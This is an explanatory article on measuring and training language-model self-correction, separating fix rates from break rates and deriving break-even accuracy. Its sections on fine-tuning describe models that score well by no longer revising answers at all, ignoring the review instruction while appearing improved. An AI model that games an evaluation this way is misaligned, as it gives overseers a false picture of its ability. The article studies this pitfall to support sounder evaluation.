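# Training language models to correct themselves without making them too reluctant to change an answer

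## What a model does when it is asked to check its own answer

In self-correction, a language model reviews an answer it has just produced and may revise it. In the simplest version, the model answers a question, then receives an instruction to look for mistakes and writes a second answer with the question and first answer still in view. Some researchers add a step in between, in which the model writes a critique that it can see when it answers again.

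A model asked to check its own answer isn't told whether that answer was right. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, ran some of their tests with a neutral instruction that began "Assume that this answer could be either correct or incorrect." Other instructions encourage the model to change its answer. One, reproduced in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026), warns that there might be an error and asks the model to correct it, "if any". A user who objects to an answer ("Are you sure?") adds a different kind of pressure, which developers train for separately.

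In one example from GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems, Terry eats 2 yogurts a day, and yogurts cost $5.00 for 4. How much does he spend on yogurt in 30 days? He needs 60 yogurts, or 15 packs of 4, so the right answer is $75.

| Outcome | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right kept | $75 | $75 |
| Right broken | $75 | $37.50 |
| Wrong fixed | $37.50 | $75 |
| Wrong kept | $37.50 | $37.50, or another wrong sum such as $150 |

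The "right broken" row is a real case from Huang and colleagues. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, correctly worked out that Terry spends $2.50 a day and multiplied by 30. When told to find problems with its answer, it again got $2.50 a day but multiplied by 15, the number of packs, instead of the number of days. On a problem about party bags, the first answer was $18 because it subtracted the absent guests twice, and the review corrected it to $24. On a problem about sheep, the review opened with an apology for a mistake but repeated the same sums and reached the same correct total of 260, so the tone of a review appears to be a poor guide to what happens to the answer.

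On a test set, the fix rate is the share of wrong first answers that become right, and the break rate is the share of right first answers that become wrong. The change rate is the share of all questions on which the first and second answers differ. Replacing one wrong answer with another raises the change rate but does not affect accuracy.

### Outside information, and revision inside a single response

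Huang and colleagues call self-correction "intrinsic" when the model relies only on its own abilities. From here on, "self-correction" means this kind unless stated otherwise. External feedback differs because it gives the model information it lacked when it wrote the first answer. For example, a programmer's test suite might run the model's code and return an error message, or a search engine might supply a page that contradicts the draft.

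An experiment by Huang and colleagues shows how much it matters whether a model changes right answers to wrong ones. They used the answer key to stop revision once an answer was right, so the model could change only wrong answers. On CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. Without the key, it fell to 38.1% after a single review.

Checking an answer in a second turn also differs from revising it within one long response. Reasoning models, which developers train to write out many intermediate steps before answering, often correct mistakes along the way. A comparison of first and second answers misses these corrections because they happen before the first answer. It measures only how the extra review affects the errors that remain.

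Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, ran the reasoning model Phi-4-reasoning-plus on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K with a cap on the length of its reasoning. On 650 problems, the model hit the cap before finishing its first attempt, and it gave a final answer from the incomplete work after a short follow-up prompt. When the model reviewed its answers, it corrected 27 wrong ones and changed 31 correct ones to wrong ones. Some of those changes may reflect where the cap interrupted its reasoning more than any judgement about the answer.

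### The training vocabulary

Developers can train a model further to change how it reviews its answers. In supervised fine-tuning, they collect example responses and adjust the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, to make similar responses more likely. For self-correction, an example might contain a question, a first answer and the second answer the developers want. The model learns to imitate these examples, and may also learn to change its answers about as often as they do.

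Reinforcement learning needs no example to copy. The model generates responses, a scoring procedure gives each one a number called the reward, and training makes the high-scoring responses more likely. Kumar and colleagues applied this to the two-step setting, under the name SCoRe, in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024). *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* includes a re-implementation in which each of the two answers gets a reward of 1 if its final result is correct and 0 otherwise. A model that changes a right answer to a wrong one therefore gets 1 for the first answer and 0 for the second.

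Training on reward alone can move a model far from its original behaviour, so developers often add a KL penalty, which is based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The penalty grows as the model's output distribution moves away from that of a reference model, usually a copy from before the training began. The SCoRe re-implementation multiplies the divergence by 0.01 and subtracts the result from the reward, so a correct answer with a divergence of 5 would earn 0.95 instead of 1.

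On-policy data are responses sampled from the current model, while off-policy data come from an earlier version or a different model. Off-policy responses may be full of mistakes that the current model no longer makes, and may lack the ones it does make. Reinforcement learning methods like SCoRe generate fresh responses during training, whereas with supervised fine-tuning the developers have to decide whose mistakes to put in the examples.

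### Why developers first wanted fewer changes

Studies from 2023 and 2024 mostly found poor results when models were prompted to review their answers without special training. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after two. Llama-2, an open model from Meta, fell from 62.0% to 43.5% and then 36.5%. These two models were tested on only 200 problems, so GPT-4's first drop was a net loss of eight answers, but accuracy generally fell across models and datasets. GPT-3.5, which was tested on the full GSM8K test set, kept its first answer about three quarters of the time, but it replaced right answers with wrong ones more often than it corrected wrong ones.

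Part of the damage could have come from the wording, since an instruction to "find problems" implies that there are some. But wording cannot be the whole explanation, because Llama-2's score on CommonSenseQA fell from 64.0% to 37.5% under the neutral instruction. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not properly judge their own reasoning, and that the key to successful self-correction was to stop them from changing right answers to wrong ones. After that, it was natural to aim for fewer changes.

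In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed the literature to find out why earlier papers had reported gains from self-correction. Some studies had used the answer key during revision, and others had started from needlessly weak first answers. Huang and colleagues give an example of a weak start from a task in which the model must write text that includes 20 to 30 given words. The original first prompt did not make clear that all the words had to appear, and a review then raised coverage of the words from 53.0% to 61.1%. When the first prompt made the requirement clear, first drafts reached 81.8%, and a review lowered coverage to 75.1%.

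The survey by Kamoi and colleagues found no major study in which a prompted model successfully corrected itself on general tasks under fair conditions. Revision did work with reliable outside feedback, and also after fine-tuning on large datasets, many with more than 100,000 examples. Kamoi and colleagues concluded that the main difficulty is finding the error, since models were fairly good at fixing mistakes once they had reliable feedback.

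A model checking its own answer can change too little as well as too much. *Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, an article in Communications of the ACM, describes work by Liangming Pan of the University of Arizona and his colleagues, who tested six models on translation, text generation and mathematics. All six showed a bias towards their own output, and the bias grew stronger with more rounds of review. A model that overrates its draft will tend to leave the errors in place.

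### What newer models do

Results from 2025 and 2026 are better on the whole but depend heavily on the task. In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) built the CorrectBench benchmark and averaged the results of several correction methods over a range of models. In one method, Chain-of-Verification, the model writes and answers questions that check its draft. This raised accuracy from 86.46% to 92.23% on GSM8K and from 18.56% to 37.41% on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, but lowered it by 1.42 points on CommonSenseQA.

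The GPQA figure needs some caution because guessing would score 25% in the test's usual four-option format, so something besides poor reasoning was probably lowering the score of the first answers. A separate count for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, is more informative. On three of the harder datasets, Chain-of-Verification corrected 40.8% of the model's wrong answers and made 7.5% of its right answers wrong. Self-correction made little difference overall for DeepSeek-V3, which Tie and colleagues class as a reasoning model. They suggest that its built-in checking leaves less room for improvement.

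*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) examines which tasks benefit from having a model review its own answer. One task is SAT, in which the model must find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Solutions are hard to find but easy to check. The paper compares SAT with other tasks, including the multiple-choice part of BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The fixed and broken columns below are percentages of all questions, so fixed minus broken is the change in accuracy.

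| Model | SAT: first → second answer (%) | SAT: fixed / broken | BBEH choice: first → second answer (%) | BBEH choice: fixed / broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2512 | 34.62 → 64.96 | 32.50 / 2.10 | 27.75 → 26.50 | 8.50 / 9.75 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.64 → 93.59 | 17.90 / 0.00 | 35.00 → 34.50 | 12.75 / 13.25 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.63 → 92.74 | 14.50 / 0.40 | 39.00 → 42.75 | 7.00 / 3.25 |
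| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.68 → 82.91 | 22.60 / 0.40 | 42.00 → 47.75 | 15.50 / 9.75 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 97.00 → 100 | 3.00 / 0.00 | 84.00 → 85.07 | 4.00 / 2.93 |

On SAT, the models changed almost no correct answers to wrong ones. On BBEH, Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy hardly changed, even though about a quarter of its answers switched between right and wrong. Across BBEH subtasks, the average gain tended to be larger when answers were easier to verify (a rank correlation of 0.65), though other language models assigned the verifiability scores. The one clear case of too much revision was the word game Codenames, where Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its opening clue in about 99% of turns and its score went down.

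Smaller and older open models still lose accuracy fairly often when they revise their answers. Zhang tested 29 open-weight models, and revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, in 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and in 9 of 26 on a test of causal inference.

Some of the gains in that study are also less impressive than they look. Llama-3.1-8B improved from 17.4% to 43.0% on GSM8K, but Tie and colleagues measured 81.55% for the same model on a sample of the same dataset before any correction. Much of the improvement was probably recovery from a poor first attempt, the problem Kamoi and colleagues had warned about.

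Even the strongest current models sometimes change right answers to wrong ones when they review their work. In *Sci∏vot*, Sun, Ren and colleagues (2026) gave five of these models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, pairs of research plans and asked which was better. One plan in each pair included a senior researcher's correction. A first review corrected 422 wrong choices and changed 302 right ones to wrong. A second review corrected 264 and changed 305 to wrong. The cases are unusually hard, since Sun and colleagues selected ones on which model answers varied. The models could also reread the project files between attempts.

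Average accuracy rose from 39.2% to 44.0% after the first review, but switching choices at random would have done at least as well. The models had started with far more wrong choices than right ones, and they switched about 28% of the wrong choices and about 31% of the right ones (calculated from the published totals).

A run of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, in Zhang's study was at the other extreme. The instruction told the model to keep its first answer unless it could identify a concrete contradiction. The model had the same 533 of 1,319 GSM8K problems right before and after the review, and the other 786 answers stayed wrong.

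A model that never changes its answers won't turn a correct answer into a wrong one, but it can't correct its mistakes either. So if training makes a model change its answers less often, a drop in the number of correct answers it spoils can look like progress even when the model has only stopped correcting mistakes it could have fixed.

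## Measuring fixed and broken answers separately

To find out whether a model has become better at reviewing its work or only more reluctant to change it, an evaluator needs both answers to every question. Marking each answer right or wrong sorts the questions into the four outcomes of the yogurt example. Zhang published the counts for several runs, and two of them have the same fix rate:

| | Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K | Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ |
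|---|---|---|
| Right kept | 186 | 2,762 |
| Right broken | 44 | 159 |
| Wrong fixed | 381 | 122 |
| Wrong kept | 708 | 227 |
| Fix rate | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| Break rate | 19.1% | 5.4% |
| First → second accuracy | 17.4% → 43.0% | 89.3% → 88.2% |

The 8B model broke right answers at more than three times the 70B model's rate, yet its accuracy rose steeply while the 70B model's fell. Before review, the 8B model had 1,089 wrong answers to fix and only 230 right ones to break, while the 70B model had 349 wrong answers and 2,921 right ones.

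### How the two rates determine the net gain

Let *a* be the accuracy of the first answers, *c* the fix rate and *k* the break rate. A second answer can be right because the first was right and survived the review, which happens on a share a(1 − k) of all questions. Or the first answer was wrong and the review fixed it, which happens on a share (1 − a)c. Together these give

second accuracy = a(1 − k) + (1 − a)c

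and subtracting the first accuracy, a, leaves

net gain = (1 − a)c − ak

Both formulas are bookkeeping and hold exactly for any set of questions on which someone has counted the four outcomes. Revision breaks even when the fixes and the breaks cancel out, so that (1 − a)c = ak. Solving for a gives

break-even accuracy = c / (c + k)

Review raises a model's accuracy if the model starts below the break-even accuracy and lowers it if the model starts above. The break-even accuracy is 64.7% for the 8B model, which started at 17.4%, and 86.5% for the 70B model, which started at 89.3%.

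Under this rule, the more accurate a model already is, the higher its fix rate has to be relative to its break rate for a review to raise accuracy. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) points out that the fix rate has to be more than 3 times the break rate at 75% accuracy, and more than 19 times at 95%. If a model starts at 95% and breaks more than one in 19 of its right answers, even fixing every mistake can't make up for the loss. *Self-Correction as Feedback Control* (Liu and Meng, 2026) gives an equivalent condition, which is that revision should continue only while c/k, the ratio of the fix rate to the break rate, is greater than a/(1 − a), where a is the model's accuracy.

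The change rate also includes wrong answers replaced by other wrong ones, so it is at least (1 − a)c + ak and may be much higher. An evaluator has to measure it by comparing the answers themselves. The change rate helps an evaluator interpret a low fix rate. If two models each fix 5% of their mistakes, one may repeat the remaining 95% word for word while the other gives new wrong answers in most of those cases. Only the first model looks reluctant to change, although some of the questions may be too hard for it.

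### Different names and different denominators

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used the two rates to compare eleven models in *Confidence v.s. Critique*. Reitich and Zhang also use them, as do Liu and Meng, but the names differ from paper to paper.

| Source | Fix rate (c) | Break rate (k) |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Critique Score | 1 − Confidence Level |
| Reitich | correction rate | corruption rate |
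| Zhang | RecoveryRate | HarmRate |
| Liu and Meng | Error Correction Rate | Error Introduction Rate |

The Confidence Level is the share of right answers that stay right, so a Confidence Level of 91.7% means a break rate of 8.3%. Despite the name, it doesn't measure how confident the model sounds.

More seriously, some papers cause confusion by dividing by the number of all questions. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* and *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) both do this, though the latter counts every sampled attempt at every question. Zhang gives rates within each group in one table but plots shares of all questions when comparing prompts. The two conventions can give very different figures. For example, the 44 answers that Llama-3.1-8B broke on GSM8K are 3.3% of all questions but 19.1% of its right answers.

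To convert, divide the share of all questions fixed by 1 − a, and the share broken by a. Similar shares can give very different rates. In the figures from Stav and colleagues in the previous section, Claude Haiku 4.5 fixed 12.75% of all BBEH questions and broke 13.25%. Since only 35% of its first answers were right, it fixed about 20% of its wrong answers and broke about 38% of its right ones.

Many papers report only the accuracy before and after the model reviews its answers. Readers can use these figures to calculate the difference between the number of answers fixed and the number broken, but not either number itself. Reitich shows this with a result from Huang and colleagues, in which GPT-4's right answers on 200 GSM8K problems fell from 191 to 183. Only nine answers were wrong at the start, so the review fixed between 0 and 9 answers and broke between 8 and 17. The fix rate, meaning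 the share of wrong answers that were fixed, could be anything from 0% to 100%.

Sometimes the test procedure makes it possible to work out from the totals how many answers a model fixed and how many it broke. Huang and colleagues used the answer key to keep the model from changing right answers, and the number of right answers rose from 191 to 195. The model therefore broke none and fixed exactly four.

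### Why never changing an answer looks like progress

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* reports how well Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash corrected its answers before any training in self-correction. On MATH, a set of competition math problems, its accuracy fell from 52.6% on the first answer to 41.4% on the second. The model changed a wrong answer to a correct one on 4.6% of all problems, and a correct answer to a wrong one on 15.8%.

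Since 47.4% of the first answers were wrong, the fix rate was 4.6/47.4, or about 9.7%. The break rate was 15.8/52.6, or about 30%. The break-even accuracy is therefore about 24%, less than half the model's first-attempt accuracy of 52.6%.

Training the model to always repeat its first answer would raise second-answer accuracy by 11.2 points, to the first-answer level of 52.6%. Training it instead to make all its current fixes without changing any correct answers to wrong ones would raise accuracy to 57.2%, only 4.6 points higher than repeating.

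A model can get about 70% of the improvement available from ending the breaks without recognising any mistakes, by ignoring the instruction to review. The break rate would fall from 30% to zero, and second accuracy would rise sharply, whether the model had learned to leave right answers alone or had stopped changing answers altogether. The fix rate would distinguish the two, staying at 9.7% in the first case and dropping to zero in the second. Break-even accuracy is undefined for a model that never changes an answer, because the formula becomes zero divided by zero.

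For the same reason, a training method that raises second accuracy by 11 or 12 points from a starting point like Gemini's may have taught the model very little about finding errors. The larger gains come from raising the fix rate. If the model broke no correct answers and fixed 30% of its wrong ones, second accuracy would be about 67%.

For Llama3-8B, by contrast, Yang and colleagues found that a review raised accuracy on GSM8K from 71.0% to 78.1%, with a fix rate of 44.9% and a break rate of 8.3%. Training this model to repeat its first answers would erase the 7.1-point gain, while ending the breaks and keeping the fixes would add another 5.9 points. Both would bring the break rate to zero, so a developer who saw only that rate couldn't tell which had happened.

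The two studies used different problems and prompts as well as different models. The problems in MATH are harder, and the example instruction in the Gemini study includes a warning that there might be an error, whereas Yang and colleagues only asked the question again.

### How models compare

Yang and colleagues tested their eleven models on six datasets. On open-ended tasks, they sampled ten pairs of answers per question from open models and three from commercial ones, because a model may get the same question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Such a question counts partly towards each rate. For open models on multiple-choice tasks, they read each option's probability directly from the model.

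The break-even column below is calculated from their published rates.

| Model and dataset | First → second accuracy (%) | Fix rate (%) | Break rate (%) | Break-even accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B, GSM8K | 61.2 → 60.9 | 5.6 | 4.1 | 57.7 |
| Llama3-8B, GSM8K | 71.0 → 78.1 | 44.9 | 8.3 | 84.4 |
| Llama3-70B, GSM8K | 90.7 → 92.7 | 48.1 | 2.7 | 94.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, GSM8K | 93.6 → 92.1 | 23.9 | 3.2 | 88.2 |
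| GPT-4 Turbo, CommonsenseQA | 85.0 → 77.4 | 52.9 | 18.3 | 74.3 |

Most models kept most of their right answers and fixed few of their wrong ones. Yang and colleagues call models like DeepSeek-7B "conservative" and models like Llama3-8B "liberal", and found that models from the same family tended to behave alike. They suspect pre-training data is the cause, but did not test this. Models that fixed more wrong answers also tended to break more right ones. The two rates also moved together when Yang and colleagues changed the review prompt for Llama3-8B. A prompt that cast doubt on the answer raised both rates, and a reassuring one lowered both.

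Neither a high fix rate nor a low break rate guarantees a gain in accuracy. On CommonsenseQA, GPT-4 Turbo had the highest fix rate of all eleven models but lost the most accuracy, because it started with many right answers and broke 18.3% of them. On GSM8K, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama3-70B started from similar accuracy and broke about 3% of their right answers, but only Llama3-70B fixed enough wrong answers to improve overall. GPT-4 Turbo's fix rate on GSM8K is somewhat uncertain because it is based on about 96 wrong answers (500 problems, three samples each, 6.4% wrong).

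Whether Llama3-8B or GPT-4 Turbo is better at reviewing its work on GSM8K depends on the accuracy before review. Llama3-8B started at 71.0% and gained 7.1 points, while GPT-4 Turbo started at 93.6% and lost 1.5. If each model kept its own rates of fixing wrong answers and breaking right ones, GPT-4 Turbo would have gained 4.7 points from a start of 71.0%, and Llama3-8B would have lost 4.9 from a start of 93.6%.

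The losses here are smaller than those Huang and colleagues found, probably because the prompt was gentler. GPT-3.5 Turbo lost 3.7 points on CommonsenseQA, while an earlier version lost nearly 38 in their test.

### A single score, and what it hides

Because the net gain depends heavily on the accuracy of the first answers, Yang and colleagues also proposed the Relative Self-correction Score, which is meant to fairly compare models that start at different accuracies. It places the accuracy of the second answers on a scale between assumed worst and best cases.

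They assume that a model is at least as likely to be right after a right first answer as it was on its first attempt, and no more likely after a wrong one. In symbols, c ≤ a ≤ 1 − k. In the worst case the model fixes nothing and keeps only a share a of its right answers, for a second accuracy of a². In the best case it breaks nothing and fixes a share a of its wrong ones, which gives 2a − a². The score is then

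(second accuracy − a²) / (2a − 2a²)

A model whose accuracy doesn't change scores 0.5. On GSM8K, Llama3-8B scores 0.673 and GPT-4 Turbo 0.381.

The score can be rewritten as 0.5 plus the net gain divided by 2a(1 − a), so it is a rescaled net gain and doesn't show fixes and breaks separately. Mistral-7B on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and DeepSeek-67B on BoolQ both score 0.50. Mistral-7B fixed 2.3% of its wrong answers and broke 1.6% of its right ones, so it hardly revised at all. DeepSeek-67B fixed 23.4% and broke 10.1%. Despite their equal scores, Mistral-7B would need to learn to change more answers, while DeepSeek-67B would need to learn to choose better which ones to change.

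The assumed limits also do not always hold. In Zhang's GSM8K run, Llama-3.1-8B got 17.4% of answers right at first and then fixed 35.0% of its wrong ones, which breaks the assumption that c is no greater than a. Its score is 1.39, above the scale's intended maximum of 1.

Recomputing the score is safer than copying it. The published score for GLM4-9B on GSM8K is 0.567, which would mean an improvement, but the published accuracies fall from 64.9% to 63.7%, and recomputing the score from them gives 0.474.

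### What happens over repeated reviews

A model can also review its second answer, then its third, and so on. If the fix rate c and the break rate k stay the same in every round, accuracy approaches the level at which each round fixes as many answers as it breaks. This is the break-even condition again, so that level is c/(c + k).

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived the whole path. With L for the final level,

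accuracy after t rounds = L + (1 − c − k)ᵗ × (a − L)

Each round of correction multiplies the distance between the current accuracy and its final level by the same factor. For Llama3-8B on GSM8K, the factor is 0.468. Starting from 71.0%, the formula gives accuracies of 78.1%, 81.5% and 83.0% after the first three rounds, approaching 84.4%. For the untrained Gemini 1.5 Flash, accuracy would fall from 52.6% to 41.4%, then to 34.7%, and eventually to about 24%. The accuracy of the first answers affects the distance to the final level but not the level itself.

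To test the theory, Yang and colleagues measured the two rates in a single round and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. They tested eight models on BoolQ, one of those models on all eight datasets, and Llama3-8B on several. The predicted and observed curves were close, though the researchers judged the fit by eye from the plots. In a more demanding test, they chose the first answers themselves so that Llama3-8B started at an accuracy of 0%, 20% and so on up to 100%. Accuracy converged to the same level each time. When they used the prompt "Are you sure?", the model's accuracy on GSM8K fell towards a lower level, also as predicted.

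The direct evidence that the rates stay constant comes only from Llama3-8B. The model also received only its latest answer in each round, whereas in an ordinary conversation it would receive all the earlier ones as well.

The fix rate should fall somewhat over successive rounds because a model tends to fix the easier mistakes first. Suppose it has 100 wrong answers, 50 that it has a 40% chance of fixing in each round and 50 that it cannot fix. In the first round it fixes 20 of the 100, a rate of 20%. Of the 80 that remain, only 30 are fixable, so it fixes 12 and the rate drops to 15%. The break rate should also fall, because the less secure right answers tend to break in early rounds.

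In the research-plan test of Sun and colleagues, described in the previous section, constant fix and break rates would have predicted a rise in accuracy from 44% after the first review to about 46% after the second. Instead, accuracy fell to about 42%. The fix rate dropped from about 28% in the first review to about 19% in the second, while the break rate dropped only from about 31% to 28% (calculated from the published totals). The models could reread the project files, so the test did not match the conditions the theory describes, but it was closer to how people use such models.

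### How well the rates carry over to other questions

Using the break-even rule to decide in advance whether a model should revise means assuming that rates measured on one set of questions will hold on another. Reitich tested this assumption with computer-generated arithmetic problems at five levels of nesting, which the paper calls depths. A model solved each problem, then solved it again with a worked solution in view. The solution usually came from a different model, so this is not strictly self-correction, but the break-even rule still applies.

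Reitich measured the rates on two batches of 500 problems and predicted accuracy on a third. When Llama 3.2 supplied its own worked solution, predictions for each depth were off by 0.9 to 1.5 points on average. With two different models, the average error was between 2.7 and 5.1 points, and the worst single prediction was off by about 14.

One pair of rates for all depths predicts accuracy less well when the mix of problems changes. When Llama 3.2 supplied solutions to Mistral and every depth was equally common, a single pair predicted overall accuracy to within 0.8 points. When the test set contained problems of only one depth, the average error rose to 7.1 points. Using separate rates for each depth cut it to 3.8. The single pair had looked accurate partly because its overestimates at some depths offset its underestimates at others.

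Real test sets do not label problems by depth, so Reitich looked for other features of the question that would predict the rates of fixed and broken answers. In this test on GSM8K, Llama 3.2 wrote two candidate answers and Qwen 2.5 chose between them. Question length was of little use, but the number of sentences was a better predictor. Accuracy fell from 53.7% to 51.5% on problems with six or more sentences and rose on shorter ones. A low starting accuracy should have made a gain easier, so the rates must have been worse on the long problems. But the fall amounts to three problems out of 134, and Reitich chose sentence count after trying six features on the same data.

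The rates also depend on what the model sees and how the evaluator words the request. In another of Reitich's experiments, Llama 3.2 revised 357 of its own programs that already passed their tests. It broke 28 of them when it saw only the task and its program, and 100 when it also saw material written by Mistral. Zhang gave 11 models five review instructions for the same first answers on BoolQ. All five lowered average accuracy, but a neutral instruction lowered it the least. Wording that pushed harder for a change added more broken answers than fixed ones.

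A fix rate or break rate depends on the questions and the review instruction as well as the model. To measure the effect of training, an evaluator has to use the same questions and instruction before and after, and needs enough right answers and enough wrong ones to measure both rates. Zhang's break rate of 19.1% for Llama-3.1-8B comes from 230 right answers, and its 95% interval runs from 14.2% to 24.3%. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B gave 1,049 right answers on the same problems, and the interval for its break rate is narrower, from 3.0% to 5.5%. For accurate models, the fix rate is the less precise measurement because they give so few wrong answers.

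## Choosing fine-tuning examples: answers kept and answers changed

Developers can change the fix rate and the break rate without training by rewording the review instruction. Yang and colleagues tried three wordings on Llama3-8B. The neutral version asked the question again, the reassuring version began "I think your answer is likely to be correct", and the doubting version began "Are you sure?" The rates below are averages over GSM8K, MMLU and BoolQ. The accuracies for the reassuring and doubting prompts come from the published rates, with one correction. The doubting prompt's fix rate on MMLU must be 36.0%, because the printed 26.0% doesn't fit the published average.

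| Review prompt | Average fix rate (%) | Average break rate (%) | Second accuracy: GSM8K | MMLU | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 29.3 | 9.1 | 78.1 | 64.0 | 64.8 |
| Reassuring | 14.6 | 3.8 | 75.9 | 62.3 | 63.2 |
| Doubting | 48.7 | 32.2 | 69.1 | 57.8 | 57.5 |

The fix rate and the break rate rose and fell together, and the neutral prompt gave the highest accuracy on all three datasets. The doubting prompt did especially poorly on GSM8K, where it raised the fix rate by only 3 points and the break rate by 14.

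Worked examples in the prompt have a similar effect. Yang and colleagues placed four before the question, each with a first and a second answer. In a keep example both answers are right, and in a change example only the second is. Using more keep examples lowered both rates, and using more change examples raised them. With two of each, the model behaved much as it did with no examples.

*Corrective In-Context Learning* (2025) shows that too many examples of corrections can sharply reduce a model's accuracy. Llama-3.1 was given a prompt with examples and asked to sort news stories by topic. Some of the examples showed a wrong label followed by its correction. The model labelled 83.6% of stories correctly with ordinary examples, 83.0% when half the examples were corrections, and 13.5% when all of them were. A model that rejected every label it would otherwise have chosen would score about as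 low, because it would lose all its right answers and could gain at most the remaining 16.4%.

### Training Gemini on its own corrections

Fine-tuning might do better, because in principle it can teach a model which answers to change as well as how often to change them. Kumar and colleagues tested this in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), before turning to reinforcement learning. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash answer a large number of MATH problems and review its answers, then built two kinds of training set from the results.

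They kept only the attempts in which the model changed a wrong answer to a right one on review, and called this set STaR, after an earlier method of training a model on its own successful reasoning. They trained the model on the set, collected new attempts from the trained model, and ran this cycle three times. The untrained model fixed a wrong answer on only 4.6% of the test problems, so at a similar rate the filter would discard about 95 of every 100 attempts in the first round.

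For Pair-SFT (SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning), the researchers paired wrong answers with right answers to the same problems. The model had produced both answers in each pair but had never revised one into the other. This makes examples much easier to get, and the researchers trained on them for one round.

Neither set contained any correct first answers, so the researchers made a second version of each with keep examples added, hoping the model would learn to leave correct answers alone. In the table, the "fixed" and "broken" columns are shares of all problems, and the rates are calculated from them.

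| Training | First → second accuracy (%) | Fixed / broken (% of all problems) | Fix rate (%) | Break rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 → 41.4 | 4.6 / 15.8 | 9.7 | 30.0 |
| STaR | 55.4 → 41.2 | 5.4 / 19.6 | 12.1 | 35.4 |
| STaR with keep examples | 53.6 → 54.0 | 2.6 / 2.2 | 5.6 | 4.1 |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4 → 54.2 | 5.4 / 3.6 | 11.3 | 6.9 |
| Pair-SFT with keep examples | 55.0 → 55.0 | 0 / 0 | 0 | 0 |

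Pair-SFT without examples of kept answers raised second-answer accuracy by 12.8 points, almost entirely because the model changed fewer right answers to wrong ones. The share of problems it fixed rose only from 4.6% to 5.4%, a difference of four problems in the 500-problem test set.

Keep examples made the STaR model break fewer right answers, but they also cut its fixes by about half, from 27 problems to 13. With keep examples, the Pair-SFT model made no fixes and no breaks, so its reviews had no effect on accuracy, though it may still have swapped one wrong answer for another. It had the highest second accuracy of the five models in the table, so a developer who compared them on that figure alone would have picked the one that had stopped correcting itself.

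Before the researchers added any examples of keeping a right answer, STaR and Pair-SFT both taught the model to turn wrong answers into right ones. Yet training on STaR made the model change right answers to wrong ones more often, and training on Pair-SFT made it do so much less often. The number of examples of keeping a right answer can't explain this difference, since neither set had any. One possible reason is that the right answer in a STaR example is a revision of the wrong one, so the model may learn to revise answers in general as well as to correct mistakes. In a Pair-SFT example, the right answer was not a response to the wrong one, so training on it is close to ordinary training on right answers, with a wrong answer placed in front.

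Kumar and colleagues also measured how much the text changed between the two responses. They used edit distance, which is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another, and divided it by the combined length of the responses. The untrained model sometimes rewrote large parts of its solution, while the fine-tuned models mostly made small edits and often made none. They interpreted this as a collapse to no change, in which the model learns to write the best first answer it can and then more or less repeats it.

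A small edit can still change the final answer. Changing one digit in the last line of a solution of several hundred words hardly affects the edit distance. When trained without keep examples (those in which the answer stays the same), STaR fixed or broke 25% of all answers, so at least that many changed. Edit distance is useful for spotting word-for-word repetition, but the change rate shows more directly whether a model still revises its answers.

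### Fixing old mistakes but not new ones

The Pair-SFT model learned to fix the original Gemini model's mistakes better than its own. During training, the researchers tested it on a fixed set of first answers from the original model and on first answers it produced itself at that stage of training. Its rate of successful corrections rose on the fixed set, including on problems it had not seen in training, but fell substantially on its own answers.

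Fine-tuning changes the model's first answers as well as its second ones, so examples that were on-policy at the start become off-policy as training goes on. Kumar and colleagues call this distribution shift.

Training Gemini 1.0 Pro with Pair-SFT produced a similar pattern in programming. The model's success at repairing faulty programs by PaLM 2, an older Google model, rose from 47.3% to 59.8%. But it got worse at reviewing its own programs on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. Before training, a review raised accuracy from 53.7% to 56.7%. After training, a review lowered it from 56.1% to 54.3%. The share of tasks fixed by a review dropped from 7.9% to 4.3%, and the share broken rose from 4.9% to 6.1%.

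This comparison is less controlled than the one on MATH. All the PaLM 2 programs were faulty, so the model didn't have to decide whether to change them and had no correct ones to break. The tasks also differed. HumanEval has only 164 tasks, so the drop in fixes is about six programs.

Fresh examples from the current model would deal with distribution shift, but Kumar and colleagues concluded that they would not prevent the model from collapsing into leaving its answers unchanged. With STaR, the researchers collected new examples in every round, but the model still corrected few answers once they had added examples in which the original answer was kept.

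### Does a mixture improve both rates?

Yang and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion with a method they call Confidence-and-Critique Improvement Tuning. They gave the model a question and a first answer, which could be right or wrong, and trained it to produce the right second answer. They fine-tuned versions of Llama2-7B on examples where the first answer was right and should be kept, on examples where it was wrong and should be changed, and on a mixture of both. They compared these with a version fine-tuned to answer questions without seeing a first answer.

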